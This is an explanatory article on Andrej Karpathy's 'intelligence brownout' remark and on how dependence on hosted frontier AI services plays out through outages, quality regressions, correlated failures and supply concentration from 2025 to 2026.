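# Karpathy's "intelligence brownout" and dependence on frontier AI services

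## What Karpathy said in June 2025

An "intelligence brownout" is a loss of capability that affects many people at once when the leading AI models they rely on stop working. Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI and later directed AI at Tesla, used the phrase in a talk in San Francisco on 17 June 2025. Several AI services had failed in the days before, and he compared the effect to unreliable voltage on a power grid.

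Karpathy's phrases tend to catch on. "Vibe coding", his name for describing a program to a model and letting it write the code, became Collins Dictionary's Word of the Year, according to Fortune (2026). In June 2025 he was also speaking as a customer. In *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months*, Ma (2026) still described him in March 2026 as an independent researcher and the founder of Eureka Labs, an education start-up. He joined Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in May 2026, according to Fortune.

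### How a hosted model reaches its users

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which a company sets by training the model on enormous amounts of writing. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given time. Frontier models are too large for ordinary computers, and the companies that own the best of them mostly keep the parameters private, so people use them over the internet.

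A person does this through an app such as ChatGPT, usually on a subscription. A program does it through an API (application programming interface), by sending text and a secret key to an address that the provider runs. The provider's servers check the key and the customer's spending limits, pass the text to a cluster of specialised chips, and send back the answer as the model generates it. The customer pays by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word.

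Users own almost nothing in that chain. The sign-in system, account database, network and chips all have to work, and a fault in any of them can look much the same to the user.

### Brownout and blackout

Power companies try to keep the voltage at the socket near a fixed value, 120 volts in the United States and 230 in most of Europe. In a brownout, the voltage drops but electricity still flows. This can happen because demand exceeds supply, or because an operator short of generation deliberately lowers the voltage by a few per cent to reduce demand without disconnecting anyone.

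A heater or an old-fashioned light bulb draws power P = V²/R, where V is the voltage and R is its resistance. If R stays roughly constant, a 5 per cent drop in voltage leaves 0.95², or about 90 per cent, of the power, so bulbs dim and heaters warm up more slowly. A laptop's power supply instead draws more current to make up the difference, and some motors do the same and overheat.

A brownout lowers the voltage for everyone on the line at once, whereas a blackout cuts it to zero and stops anything without a battery or generator. That the loss is both shared and partial matters for judging Karpathy's phrase.

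### The passage in the talk

Karpathy's talk, *Software Is Changing (Again)*, was a keynote at AI Startup School, an event for students held by the start-up investor Y Combinator. The talk was mostly about programming. Karpathy argued that language models are a new kind of computer that people program in English, and that students entering the industry should be fluent in this style of programming as well as the older ones. The comparison with utilities takes up only part of a five-minute stretch near the beginning, and the brownout remark is an aside in that comparison.

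He started from the computer scientist Andrew Ng's saying, "AI is the new electricity", and compared AI companies to utilities. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spend capital to train a model, as a utility does to build the grid. They then bear running costs to serve the model's output through APIs, as a utility does to deliver power. Access is metered and priced per million tokens, as electricity is per kilowatt-hour. Customers also demand a quick response, high uptime (the share of time the service works) and "consistent quality", as they do from a utility.

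Karpathy next discussed backup power. A building with its own generator has a transfer switch, which moves the wiring from the grid to the generator when the grid fails. He compared this switch to OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API, so that a program can change models with little more than a new name in the request. He thought model users had one advantage over householders. A street rarely has six sets of power lines, but models are software and do not compete for physical space, so a customer can have half a dozen "electricity providers" and switch among them.

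Karpathy then said that many models had gone down "in the last few days" and that people had been stuck. When the best models fail, he said, the result is "an intelligence brownout in the world", which he compared to unreliable voltage, and "the planet just gets dumber". He said this effect grows with reliance on the models, which he already considered dramatic and expected to increase.

Karpathy could speak of the whole planet because ordinary people had adopted language models early, a point he made later in the talk. He observed that new technologies have usually gone to governments and corporations first, since they are expensive at the start; early computers calculated ballistics for the military. With language models, ordinary people were asking how to boil an egg while large institutions lagged behind. If he was right about that order, an outage in 2025 directly affected individuals,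 who are unlikely to have a contingency plan for losing a chatbot.

### The outages he had in mind

Karpathy didn't name a company, but two failures in the preceding week fit his description. On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT and OpenAI's API returned errors and slow answers for much of the day. A routine operating-system update had disconnected many of OpenAI's GPU servers from the network, leaving too little capacity to meet demand.

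Two days later Google Cloud, which rents computing to other businesses, failed around the world for several hours. A policy record with blank fields had reached Service Control, the system that checks whether each API request is allowed. The software could not handle the blanks and crashed. Google's systems copy such records worldwide within seconds, so the crashes spread across regions. The outage disrupted Google's own service for hosting AI models, as well as outside companies that depended on Google's cloud.

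OpenAI lost some of its own machines, but the rest kept running, so some requests still got through while others failed or slowed down. That is more like low voltage than Karpathy's picture of people unable to work suggests. Google's fault was in a layer shared by many services, so customers of separate businesses lost service at the same time. "A lot of the LLMs went down" is a fair summary of the week only if one counts both outages.

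### The phrase after the talk

Karpathy's talk is the earliest recorded use of "intelligence brownout" found so far, though people often credit the phrase to his posts on X. News of the talk spread quickly. In *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, Wang (2025) reconstructed the argument from attendees' posts on the day of the talk, before Y Combinator released the video on 19 June.

Karpathy returned to the phrase on X about nine months later. Latent Space's *Replit Agent 4* (2026), a newsletter covering 10 and 11 March, paraphrased a post in which he said that an OAuth outage had wiped out his "autoresearch labs" and described future interruptions of frontier models as potential "intelligence brownouts". OAuth is a standard method of signing in to one service from another. The timing and symptoms match an incident on 11 March that, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including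 login issues for Claude Code)* (2026), blocked new sign-ins to its programming tool but left the API working.

Autoresearch was Karpathy's experiment in letting an AI agent improve the training of a small language model. Unsupervised, the agent changed the training code, ran it, measured the result and tried again. Fortune reported that in one two-day run the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, which cut the training time of a larger model by 11 per cent.

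An outage disrupts an unattended loop more than it disrupted the workers stranded in June 2025. A programmer who loses a model can still write code, more slowly, but the loop stops because the model was making all the decisions. As more work runs in unattended loops, "brownout" becomes too mild a word for an outage.

### Where the comparison fits and where it strains

To the programmer, an outage looks at first like a blackout, since the request fails and leaves them "stuck and unable to work". "Brownout" makes better sense as a description of what happens to the total thinking that a society's people and models do in an hour. When the best models fail, that total drops but doesn't reach zero, because people still have their own heads, their older tools and whichever models still respond. The phrase "the planet just gets dumber" fits this reading, which is probably what Karpathy meant.

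How severe an intelligence brownout is depends on how much work people had moved to the failed models and how good the remaining help is. Karpathy's brownout remark covers only the first factor. His comparison of switching between models to using an electrical transfer switch relates to the second.

A model service that keeps answering but gives worse answers is a closer counterpart to sagging voltage. The blogger jsfour adopted the phrase for this in *Intelligence brownouts* in 2026, after periods in which Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code seemed to get "dumber". Anthropic had traced one such period to changes in the tool, not in the underlying model. It had made those changes to shorten delays so long that the program appeared frozen. Grid operators make a similar trade when they lower the voltage, giving everyone a little less power so that the service stays usable.

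A voltmeter can show whether the voltage on a grid has dropped, but jsfour found the decline in quality hard even to describe. Karpathy's analogy could cover this kind of failure, since he demands "consistent quality", but his brownout remark uses the term more narrowly, for models that "go down".

The transfer switch is the weakest part of the analogy. A refrigerator runs equally well on grid or generator power at the right voltage and frequency, but models are not interchangeable in this way. Karpathy gave the reason later in the talk when he described their "jagged intelligence", meaning that they outperform people on some problems but make mistakes that almost no person would make, such as insisting that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. If models have different weak spots, instructions carefully adjusted for one may fail on another in ways that take time to notice.

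Karpathy also gave an example of how users can avoid depending on one provider. The code editor Cursor lets them choose an OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model from a menu, much as the same application can run on Windows, Linux or a Mac. Switching is easy, but the new model may not do the work as well, and that risk is greater for a long programming job than for a simple question.

His point about physical space also needs qualifying. The models are software, but they run on chips in buildings, and Google's outage had just shown how many separate businesses can depend on one cloud. A fire in a data centre could cut off every supplier that runs there. A second supplier also needs idle chips when the first one's customers arrive. Grid operators keep generating capacity in reserve for this, but having several models to choose from doesn't guarantee spare computing capacity.

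Immediately after the brownout remark, Karpathy said that models also resemble chip factories, or fabs. He argued that building a model takes far more money than building a power station, and that the research secrets are concentrated in a few laboratories. He compared a generation of chip-making technology to a computing cluster of a certain maximum speed, a laboratory that trains on Nvidia's chips to a chip designer without a factory, and Google, which has its own chips, to Intel. He then qualified the comparison, because software is easier to change than a factory and so harder to defend against competitors.

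This analogy may be more useful for understanding dependence. A householder who distrusts the grid can buy a generator and get full voltage from it, but hardly anyone who distrusts the frontier laboratories can build a frontier model.

Karpathy's favorite comparison was with operating systems. He said models are complicated software ecosystems, not "just electricity or water" that comes out of the tap as a commodity. In this comparison, a few closed products are like Windows and macOS, and an open one, at the time Meta's Llama, might grow into something like Linux. People who switch operating systems have to relearn habits and replace tools, which is roughly what the comparison with electricity leaves out.

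The talk's comparison with 1960s computing describes an outage better than its comparison with the grid. Computers then cost so much that many people shared one central machine through terminals, an arrangement called time-sharing, and Karpathy thought language models had returned computing to that stage. When a shared mainframe stops, every terminal goes dead at once and its users fall back on paper. In the notes to the video, Karpathy (2025) wrote that models are distributed like utilities "(for now)". The qualification follows from the history, since personal computers eventually ended the dependence on the mainframe. In 2025 he saw only early signs of a similar shift for language models, because running them at home did not yet make economic sense.

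## How hosted models failed from August 2025 to spring 2026

In the ten months after Karpathy's talk, Anthropic's Claude service failed at almost every stage between a user's prompt and the model's answer. Anthropic's public explanations of several of these failures show what went wrong at each stage.

Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector, divides an AI service into four layers (IEEE ComSoc, *Ookla*, 2026). The edge layer brings in traffic from the internet, and the cloud layer supplies computers, storage and databases. The provider's orchestration layer handles sign-in, picks a server and rations capacity. The product sits on top of these and is the only part people see.

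### Sign-in and the serving network

People can lose access to a service while its models work normally. On 2 March 2026, Claude's website showed visitors an error message, but the API kept running, according to Tech Newsday's *Claude experiences global outage amid surge in app downloads* (2026). Claude had just become the top free app in Apple's US store. Anthropic blamed "unprecedented demand", which Tom's Guide's *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* linked to a campaign urging people to cancel ChatGPT over OpenAI's work with the US military.

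The sign-in failure of 11 March, which probably stopped Karpathy's research loops, happened when Anthropic's main application database slowed down badly after routine maintenance, without a surge in demand. According to Anthropic's report that day, the website was slow or failed from 14:17 to 17:11 UTC, and Claude Code users could neither sign in nor renew a sign-in. An OAuth sign-in typically lasts a limited time, so a program that was already running could continue until it had to renew. Programs that used an API key had no sign-in to renew, so access to the same model depended on how a customer had signed up for it.

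After sign-in, a load balancer sends the request to a group of servers. A frontier model is too big for one chip, so the machines that run it have to exchange data constantly. On 26 and 27 March the network between parts of this system slowed down, and requests to Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 began to fail. According to Anthropic's *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026), Sonnet recovered by noon UTC on 27 March. More than an hour later about 0.4 per cent of Opus requests were still failing, a rate the company called "still high". The incident ended at 16:30, after engineers moved the work to healthy machines. This time users could not avoid the problem with an API key, because the fault came after the point where website and API requests join the same path.

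Some failures started in another company's systems. On 20 October 2025, a fault in DNS, the internet's address book, disrupted a database service at Amazon's cloud business, AWS. US users filed more than 315,000 reports, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. Nine days later, they filed nearly 96,000 after a fault in Azure Front Door, which directs web traffic into Microsoft's cloud. On 18 November, a failure at Cloudflare, which relays traffic between many websites and their visitors, disrupted OpenAI's services, according to nocode.tech.

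### Bad answers from working servers

In August and early September 2025 Claude kept answering, but some of its answers were worse than usual, and users saw no error message that would have prompted them to wait or go elsewhere. Anthropic traced users' complaints to three overlapping bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

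The earliest bug, which began on 5 August, sent a small share of short Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for prompts of up to a million tokens, and these requests got poorer answers. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing sent many more requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. It rarely affected customers who reached Claude through Google's cloud. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a forum thread that quotes Anthropic's account, puts the affected share of their requests at less than 0.0004 per cent. One commenter there guessed that the long-prompt servers saved memory in some way that made them worse at short prompts.

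Routing was also "sticky", according to an unofficial summary of the same account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A follow-up message tended to go to the same server as the previous one, so one person could get poor answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing.

The other two bugs affected the step that picks the next token. A model gives every possible token a probability, and the serving software then chooses among the most likely ones. In late August, a misconfiguration on servers with Google's TPU chips sometimes gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

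The third bug came from a compiler, the program that translates the serving code into instructions for a particular chip. To save time, the serving code used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens, and the compiler translated it wrongly. Rootly, which sells incident-management software, explains that the result sometimes left out the most probable token. A model completing "The capital of France is" could then give "Paris" the highest probability and still be unable to choose it. Anthropic found the fault in its small model Haiku 3.5 and, according to a 12 September addition to its *Model output quality* (2025), in the older Opus 3.

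### The product around the model

Complaints returned in March 2026, this time about Claude Code. Claude Code is a program that decides what text the model receives, runs the commands the model generates and sends back the results. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in this program. Customers who called the models through the API with their own software were unaffected.

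On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort" from high to medium. This setting controls how much the model works through a problem in writing before it acts. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results with much shorter waits. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on the default. It reversed the change on 7 April.

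The second change, on 26 March, affected how Claude Code handled the model's earlier reasoning. A language model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the conversation each time, including that reasoning. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, to avoid repeating the work, and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the cache would be gone, so Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning once to reduce the processing needed for the first request. A bug made it drop the reasoning on every later turn as well, so Claude kept editing files without the reasoning that had led it to start. The altered conversations also no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

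The last change came on 16 April, when Anthropic added one instruction to the system prompt, the text that the program sends before the user's words, to make its new Opus 4.7 less wordy. The instruction limited Claude to 25 words between actions, and to 100 in a final reply unless the task needed more. A broader set of tests later showed a 3 per cent drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

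The blogger jsfour uses "brownout" to mean a drop in quality. The lower effort setting fits that meaning best of the three changes, though Claude Code users who found the setting could raise it again.

### Why monitors missed it

An ordinary monitor sends a request every minute or so and checks that an answer arrives within a time limit and without an error code. A wrong answer passes if it is fast and well-formed. The readings would probably have improved after the change of 4 March, because answers came sooner.

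To detect a decline in quality, testers give the model tasks with known answers and compare scores over time, but small declines are hard to distinguish from chance variation. Suppose a model solves 70 per cent of a set of 500 independent tasks. Chance alone gives the difference between two such runs a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2.9 percentage points, which is nearly as large as a real drop of three points. For that drop to equal two standard errors, each run would need almost 1,900 tasks, or fewer if the same tasks tend to succeed or fail in both runs.

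Anthropic's testing also missed these problems. InfoQ (2026) reported that staff were using different builds of Claude Code from the public one, and that the test suite was too narrow to detect the damage from the new instruction. The memory bug had passed human and automated code review. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from engineers trying to reproduce it. They took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its own models review the faulty code, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while Opus 4.6 did not.

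Users were better at detecting these failures, but slow. Anthropic described the 2025 routing bug in a notice on 8 September, about a month after the bug began (IsDown, *Model output quality*, 2025). In early March 2026, the company began investigating new complaints, but at first could not distinguish them from the usual ones. One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in Laurenzo's analysis, but InfoQ judged that the symptoms matched closely.

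Some users suspected that Anthropic was quietly serving a weaker Claude to save computing power. Anthropic denied this in September 2025, writing "We never reduce model quality due to demand" (quoted in Willison, 2025) and blaming the problems on bugs alone. It denied it again in April 2026, saying that it never intentionally degraded its models.

The complaints were sound, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, concluded that they were "grounded in real problems". Outsiders have little evidence of Anthropic's motives beyond the company's word, but the mechanisms mostly support its account. The memory bug caused extra computation, which counts against a motive of saving computing power. The change in reasoning effort could more plausibly have had that motive, since less reasoning uses less computing power. Anthropic made the change deliberately, knowing it would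 reduce quality somewhat, at a time when it was telling Fortune (2026) that more capacity was on its way. The April denial holds if "our models" means the trained parameters and excludes the setting that controls how long they reason, but that distinction would matter little to users whose code got worse.

### Counting the bad days

Ookla produced the best-known count of AI disruption in this period. It analysed US reports to Downdetector from 1 January 2025 to 16 April 2026 and called a day "high-signal" when a service received more than ten times its median number of daily reports. Across Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, the number of such days rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for 7, Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2.

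The definition is harsh on fast-growing services. Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025 and 314,996 in the first quarter of 2026. If the median covers the whole period, the quiet early months lower the threshold for later days. ChatGPT's median in April 2026 was 1,166 reports a day, so on that baseline a day would need nearly 12,000 reports to count. ChatGPT can still have very bad days, with about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025, but its typical day has improved, with the median down from 2,157 in April 2025.

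User reports count the people who noticed a problem and reported it. They can't show what share of requests failed, and they leave out automated programs that call an API, since those don't submit reports. tbreak warned that trackers based on user reports can also spike when many people merely search for a brand, and lag when only one model is having problems.

Ookla's series ends in April 2026, but Pingoru counts the incident notices that providers post themselves for later months. Its *Claude.ai Outage History* (2026) lists 36 incidents in April, 44 in July and nine in September. Its *OpenAI Outage History* (2026), which covers all of OpenAI's products, shows a rise from 29 in April to 43 in October. These counts are a rough guide because a billing fault and a general outage each count as one incident. OpenAI had at least one incident open for 58 per cent of the hours in July, but ChatGPT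 was clearly not down for more than half the month.

### What an uptime figure allows

A 30-day month has 720 hours, so 99 per cent uptime allows 7.2 hours of downtime, and 99.9 per cent allows 43 minutes.

Claude's API availability was near the lower of these figures in spring 2026. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) put it at about 99.05 per cent over the 90 days to late April, or roughly 20 hours of disruption. The institute considered this substandard for business use. The table converts later and earlier figures to hours per 30 days. The Claude figures come from Anthropic (2026) for June and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* for September. The OpenAI figures come from OpenAI (2026) for the winter, Notebookcheck for September and OpenAI's status page for November.

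| Figures published | Chat app | API | Coding tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, 10 June 2026 | 98.82% (8.5 h) | 99.17% (6.0 h) | 99.02% (7.1 h) |
| Claude, 4 September 2026 | 99.4% (4.3 h) | 99.5% (3.6 h) | 99.44% (4.0 h) |
| OpenAI, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.91% (39 min) | 99.99% (4 min) | 100% (0) |
| OpenAI, 4 September 2026 | 99.64% (2.6 h) | 99.94% (26 min) | 100% (0) |
| OpenAI, 26 November 2026 | 99.26% (5.3 h) | 99.97% (13 min) | 99.94% (26 min) |

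These figures support part of Ookla's ranking. Claude was less reliable than OpenAI's services in early 2026, and it had improved by the autumn. The September figures include the overlapping outages of 3 September.

ChatGPT's 99.26 per cent uptime may exaggerate its decline. The figure covers a group of 16 components and is lower than the figure for any one of them, probably because the group counts as failing whenever any component fails. Ordinary conversations had 99.95 per cent uptime, equivalent to about 22 minutes of downtime in 30 days. OpenAI also averages over all models and subscription levels, so a customer who depends on one model may have much lower uptime than the published figure.

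A good availability figure for the model also doesn't guarantee that the work gets done. For just over 24 hours on 12 and 13 November 2026, many requests to the mail, calendar and search tools that connect Claude to Microsoft 365 returned errors because Microsoft's service had failed (Anthropic, 2026). An assistant used to sort someone's mail often couldn't open the mailbox, even when the model was running well.

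## When several providers failed together in 2026

A customer with accounts at two AI companies could have kept working through most of the failures described so far by switching to the other company. That was much harder on Thursday 3 September 2026, because Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had errors at once. Grok is made by SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which Elon Musk's SpaceX acquired earlier that year.

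Smaller overlaps had occurred before, such as on 20 April, when ChatGPT and Claude both went down, according to LADbible's *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (2026). But in *Widespread AI outage underway*, Walker (2026) considered it unusual for all three services to fail together.

### 3 September, hour by hour

Dates in the table are in UTC, which is seven hours ahead of California. Most of Claude's times come from IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), which copies Anthropic's updates. OpenAI's times come from its statement to WIRED and from Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status page. Codex is OpenAI's programming tool.

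| UTC | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:37–12:56 | Claude Sonnet 5 has a short spell of errors |
| 13:23 | Anthropic reports errors in Claude Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 |
| 13:30 | Grok fails on the web, in its apps, on X and through its API |
| 13:41 | Anthropic says it has identified the cause |
| 14:43 | OpenAI's routing error begins, and some users lose ChatGPT and Codex |
| 14:58 | OpenAI opens an incident on its status page |
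| 15:17 | OpenAI puts a fix in place |
| 15:25 | Only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 still have raised error rates at Anthropic |
| 16:16 | Claude's errors end |
| 16:55 | OpenAI closes its incident |
| 17:07 | Grok's outage ends |

How long all three were failing depends on when ChatGPT recovered. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) put the overlap at 93 minutes, from the start of the routing error to Claude's recovery. If ChatGPT recovered as soon as OpenAI applied its fix, the overlap was 34 minutes. The actual figure may be in between, since *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) mentions a second period of errors on OpenAI's status page.

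The evidence that Google's Gemini also failed is weak, although some press reports included it. According to Notebookcheck, Downdetector collected around 500 reports about Gemini, against peaks of more than 35,000 for ChatGPT, 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok. Many people were checking that morning whether AI was down, which could explain a few hundred reports. Google recorded no incident.

Duke University in North Carolina offers its staff and students both Claude and OpenAI's models, and its IT department posted updates about both. Duke OIT's *AI* (2026) announced that Claude was back, then reported at 17:04 UTC that OpenAI's services seemed to have recovered. The department closed the incident at 18:33.

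### What the companies said

SpaceXAI apologised to Grok's users and to unnamed "impacted compute partners" for an outage at its "Memphis compute center". It didn't say what caused the outage, though Musk promised "corrective action", according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026).

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* noted that Anthropic called its problem an "infrastructure issue" and mentioned no outside supplier. OpenAI blamed a "routing error" and has since added the label "Write-up published" to its incident record. No comparable document from Anthropic or SpaceXAI is known.

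None of the three companies has linked its failure to another's. Everything beyond these statements and the times in the table is inference.

### Claude and Grok

The case for a shared cause is strongest for these two because Anthropic rents computing capacity from SpaceX. In May 2026 it leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Ji's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic planned to use the chips to answer requests from Claude's paying subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX's Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026). A failure there would therefore affect users directly, rather than only delaying the next model as a failure at a training site would.

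SpaceXAI didn't say which Memphis site had failed. *Colossus 1* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI's directory of data centres, lists Anthropic as that site's only user. If that was still true in September, a fault confined to Colossus 1 would have left Grok running. The newer Colossus 2 has about four times the computing power, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists its users as Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the code-editor company Cursor. A fault at Colossus 2, or in something that both sites depend on, would explain why both Claude and Grok failed.

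The timing fits. Anthropic's first notice came seven minutes before Grok's, but the order means little because a status page shows when staff posted a notice, not when the machines stopped. Most Claude models also recovered well before Grok did, as one would expect if Anthropic had moved work to its other suppliers, which include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

If the failures were unrelated, the chance of some Claude incident starting within seven minutes of a given moment, before or after, would be between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent at the rates Pingoru counted for July and September. The real chance is probably higher, because incidents tend to bunch in working hours, when traffic is heavy and engineers are changing things. Picking out the one day when the times matched also involves some hindsight. Even so, a shared cause looks like a better explanation than coincidence, because the two companies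 use the same data centre.

Some facts weaken the case that Memphis caused Anthropic's errors. The brief Sonnet 5 errors came more than half an hour before Grok failed, so at least some of Anthropic's errors that morning may have had a separate cause. SpaceX also has other customers who could be the "compute partners". *xAI's Colossus Cluster* (measuredai, 2026) lists Google and Cursor among them, although Google's contract gave SpaceX until 30 September to deliver the chips. Anthropic had also blamed a supplier only days earlier, when it attributed a fault on 28 August to "an upstream cloud provider". Its silence about Memphis could mean that Memphis wasn't the cause, or that Anthropic preferred not to criticise a supplier that is also a competitor.

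A link between Claude's failure and the Memphis outage is likely, then, but unconfirmed.

### Why ChatGPT failed too

Early speculation centred on a cloud or network company that serves all three. Some coverage named the eastern US region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no cloud outage that day, and Cloudflare denied having one. A shared dependency that no public status page covers could still have caused the failures.

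ITPro also reported a "domino" theory from users on X, who suggested that people locked out of Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT by switching to it. People do switch services during outages. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported that searches for Claude nearly doubled during an earlier ChatGPT outage, and traffic to the Chinese service DeepSeek rose by 109 per cent. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity faltered on the same morning as ChatGPT. OpenAI (2024) traced its failure to an overloaded database, but that does not explain why the other two faltered.

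In both of those cases the biggest service failed first, so many of its users moved to smaller ones. In September 2026 users would have had to move from two smaller services to the biggest, where they would have increased traffic by a smaller percentage. The components that OpenAI listed as failing also count against the theory. According to Notebookcheck, 15 belonged to ChatGPT and four to Codex. Programs that switch automatically from Claude to OpenAI use OpenAI's API, which wasn't on the list.

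An unrelated mistake at OpenAI could explain the overlap without any such chain of events. On 14 July, a change to OpenAI's internal routing sent far too much web traffic to a small part of its capacity, and some users couldn't load ChatGPT for about 40 minutes. OpenAI says the routing error in September lasted 34 minutes. The company logged 36 incidents in July and 19 in August, so an overlap would be unremarkable. At those rates, the chance that at least one begins during a Claude outage of nearly three hours is roughly 7 to 13 per cent, though few OpenAI incidents are as large as the one in September.

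Coincidence best explains why ChatGPT also failed that morning, even if Claude and Grok failed for the same reason. A surge of users could still have contributed, for example by prompting a hurried change in routing.

### Rival models in the same building

Models compete for space on the chips that run them, so Karpathy's point that they don't compete for physical space isn't true there. A chip's memory can hold only so many parameters, so SpaceXAI couldn't also run Grok on the chips it had leased to Anthropic.

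*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX instead leased the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Claude and Grok, two rival services, thus came to depend on one owner's buildings in one city, and a customer choosing between them would have had no reason to suspect it.

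Suppliers that share a network can also fail together. On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, which then carried about a fifth of the web, had what its chief executive called its worst outage since 2019. A change to database permissions had put duplicate entries in a file used by the system that decides which automated visitors a website will admit. The file doubled in size, exceeded a limit in the software and crashed it on machines around the world. The outage cut off ChatGPT, X and the outage-tracking site Downdetector for several hours, according to The Verge's *Cloudflare outage postmortem*. As in the Google Cloud outage of June 2025, a faulty record spread to every region before anyone could stop it.

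OpenAI (2026) described another example, from 23 July 2026. An infrastructure provider made a mistake during network maintenance that disrupted traffic in and out of one region. As service recovered, the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic caused a second disruption. ChatGPT, Codex and the API all had errors over nearly seven hours.

Karpathy was right that customers would have a choice of models, but the number of models available doesn't measure how independent they are of one another.

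### The arithmetic of failing together

If two providers are each down 1 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01 × 0.01, or one 10,000th, of the time. In a year of 8,760 hours, that is about 53 minutes. With a third such provider, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year.

If half of one provider's downtime coincides with the other's, both are down for 0.5 × 0.01 × 8,760, or about 44 hours a year. That is 50 times as long as if their outages were independent, though each provider's uptime figure is the same in both cases. In general, the share of time both are down is p × c, where p is the share of time the first provider is down and c is the chance that the second is down when the first is. If outages are independent, c equals p. Even if c is only 5 per cent, the two are down together for 4.4 hours a year.

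Two providers' failures can be correlated even if the providers share no equipment. If all their failures occur within the same 40 working hours of each 168-hour week, but are otherwise independent, their shared downtime rises 4.2-fold, from 53 minutes to 3.7 hours. That downtime also occurs when customers most need the service.

A rough estimate from the uptimes reported in early September is that ChatGPT and Claude's website would be down together for about 2.8 minutes in 90 days if they failed independently. On 3 September, ChatGPT and Claude had errors at the same time for at least 34 minutes, as much overlap as independent failures would produce in three years. One morning isn't enough to establish a rate, and if ChatGPT's errors that morning were a coincidence, the next such overlap could be years away, though the outage of 20 April suggests it may come sooner.

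### When someone decides to cut supply

Reliability figures don't account for deliberate withdrawals of a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the episode as part of what amounts to a licensing system.

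The models were unavailable for 19 days, about five times the downtime that 99 per cent uptime allows in a year. Engineers could not have restored them sooner by repairing something. Customers could still use Anthropic's less advanced models, so the withdrawal was more like a deliberate reduction in voltage than most technical outages are.

A second American supplier only partly protects against such a decision, because the same government can restrict both. According to Lawfare, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

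Private companies can also cut supply. After the Colossus 1 deal, Musk wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide whether it had, and called this condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. Anthropic's customers are also exposed to that risk, although they have no contract with SpaceX. Google's agreement with SpaceX has a more ordinary exit clause. From the end of 2026, either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to measuredai.

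### Is concentration a systemic risk?

A risk is systemic when one failure can spread through a whole sector. Financial regulators have studied this more than most, because banks that look separate often rely on the same few suppliers. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (October 2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the major economies, says it wants authorities to watch the industry's reliance on a few outside companies for chips, cloud computing and pre-trained models, among other weaknesses. The seriousness of that reliance depends on how critical the work is and how easily a bank could replace the supplier.

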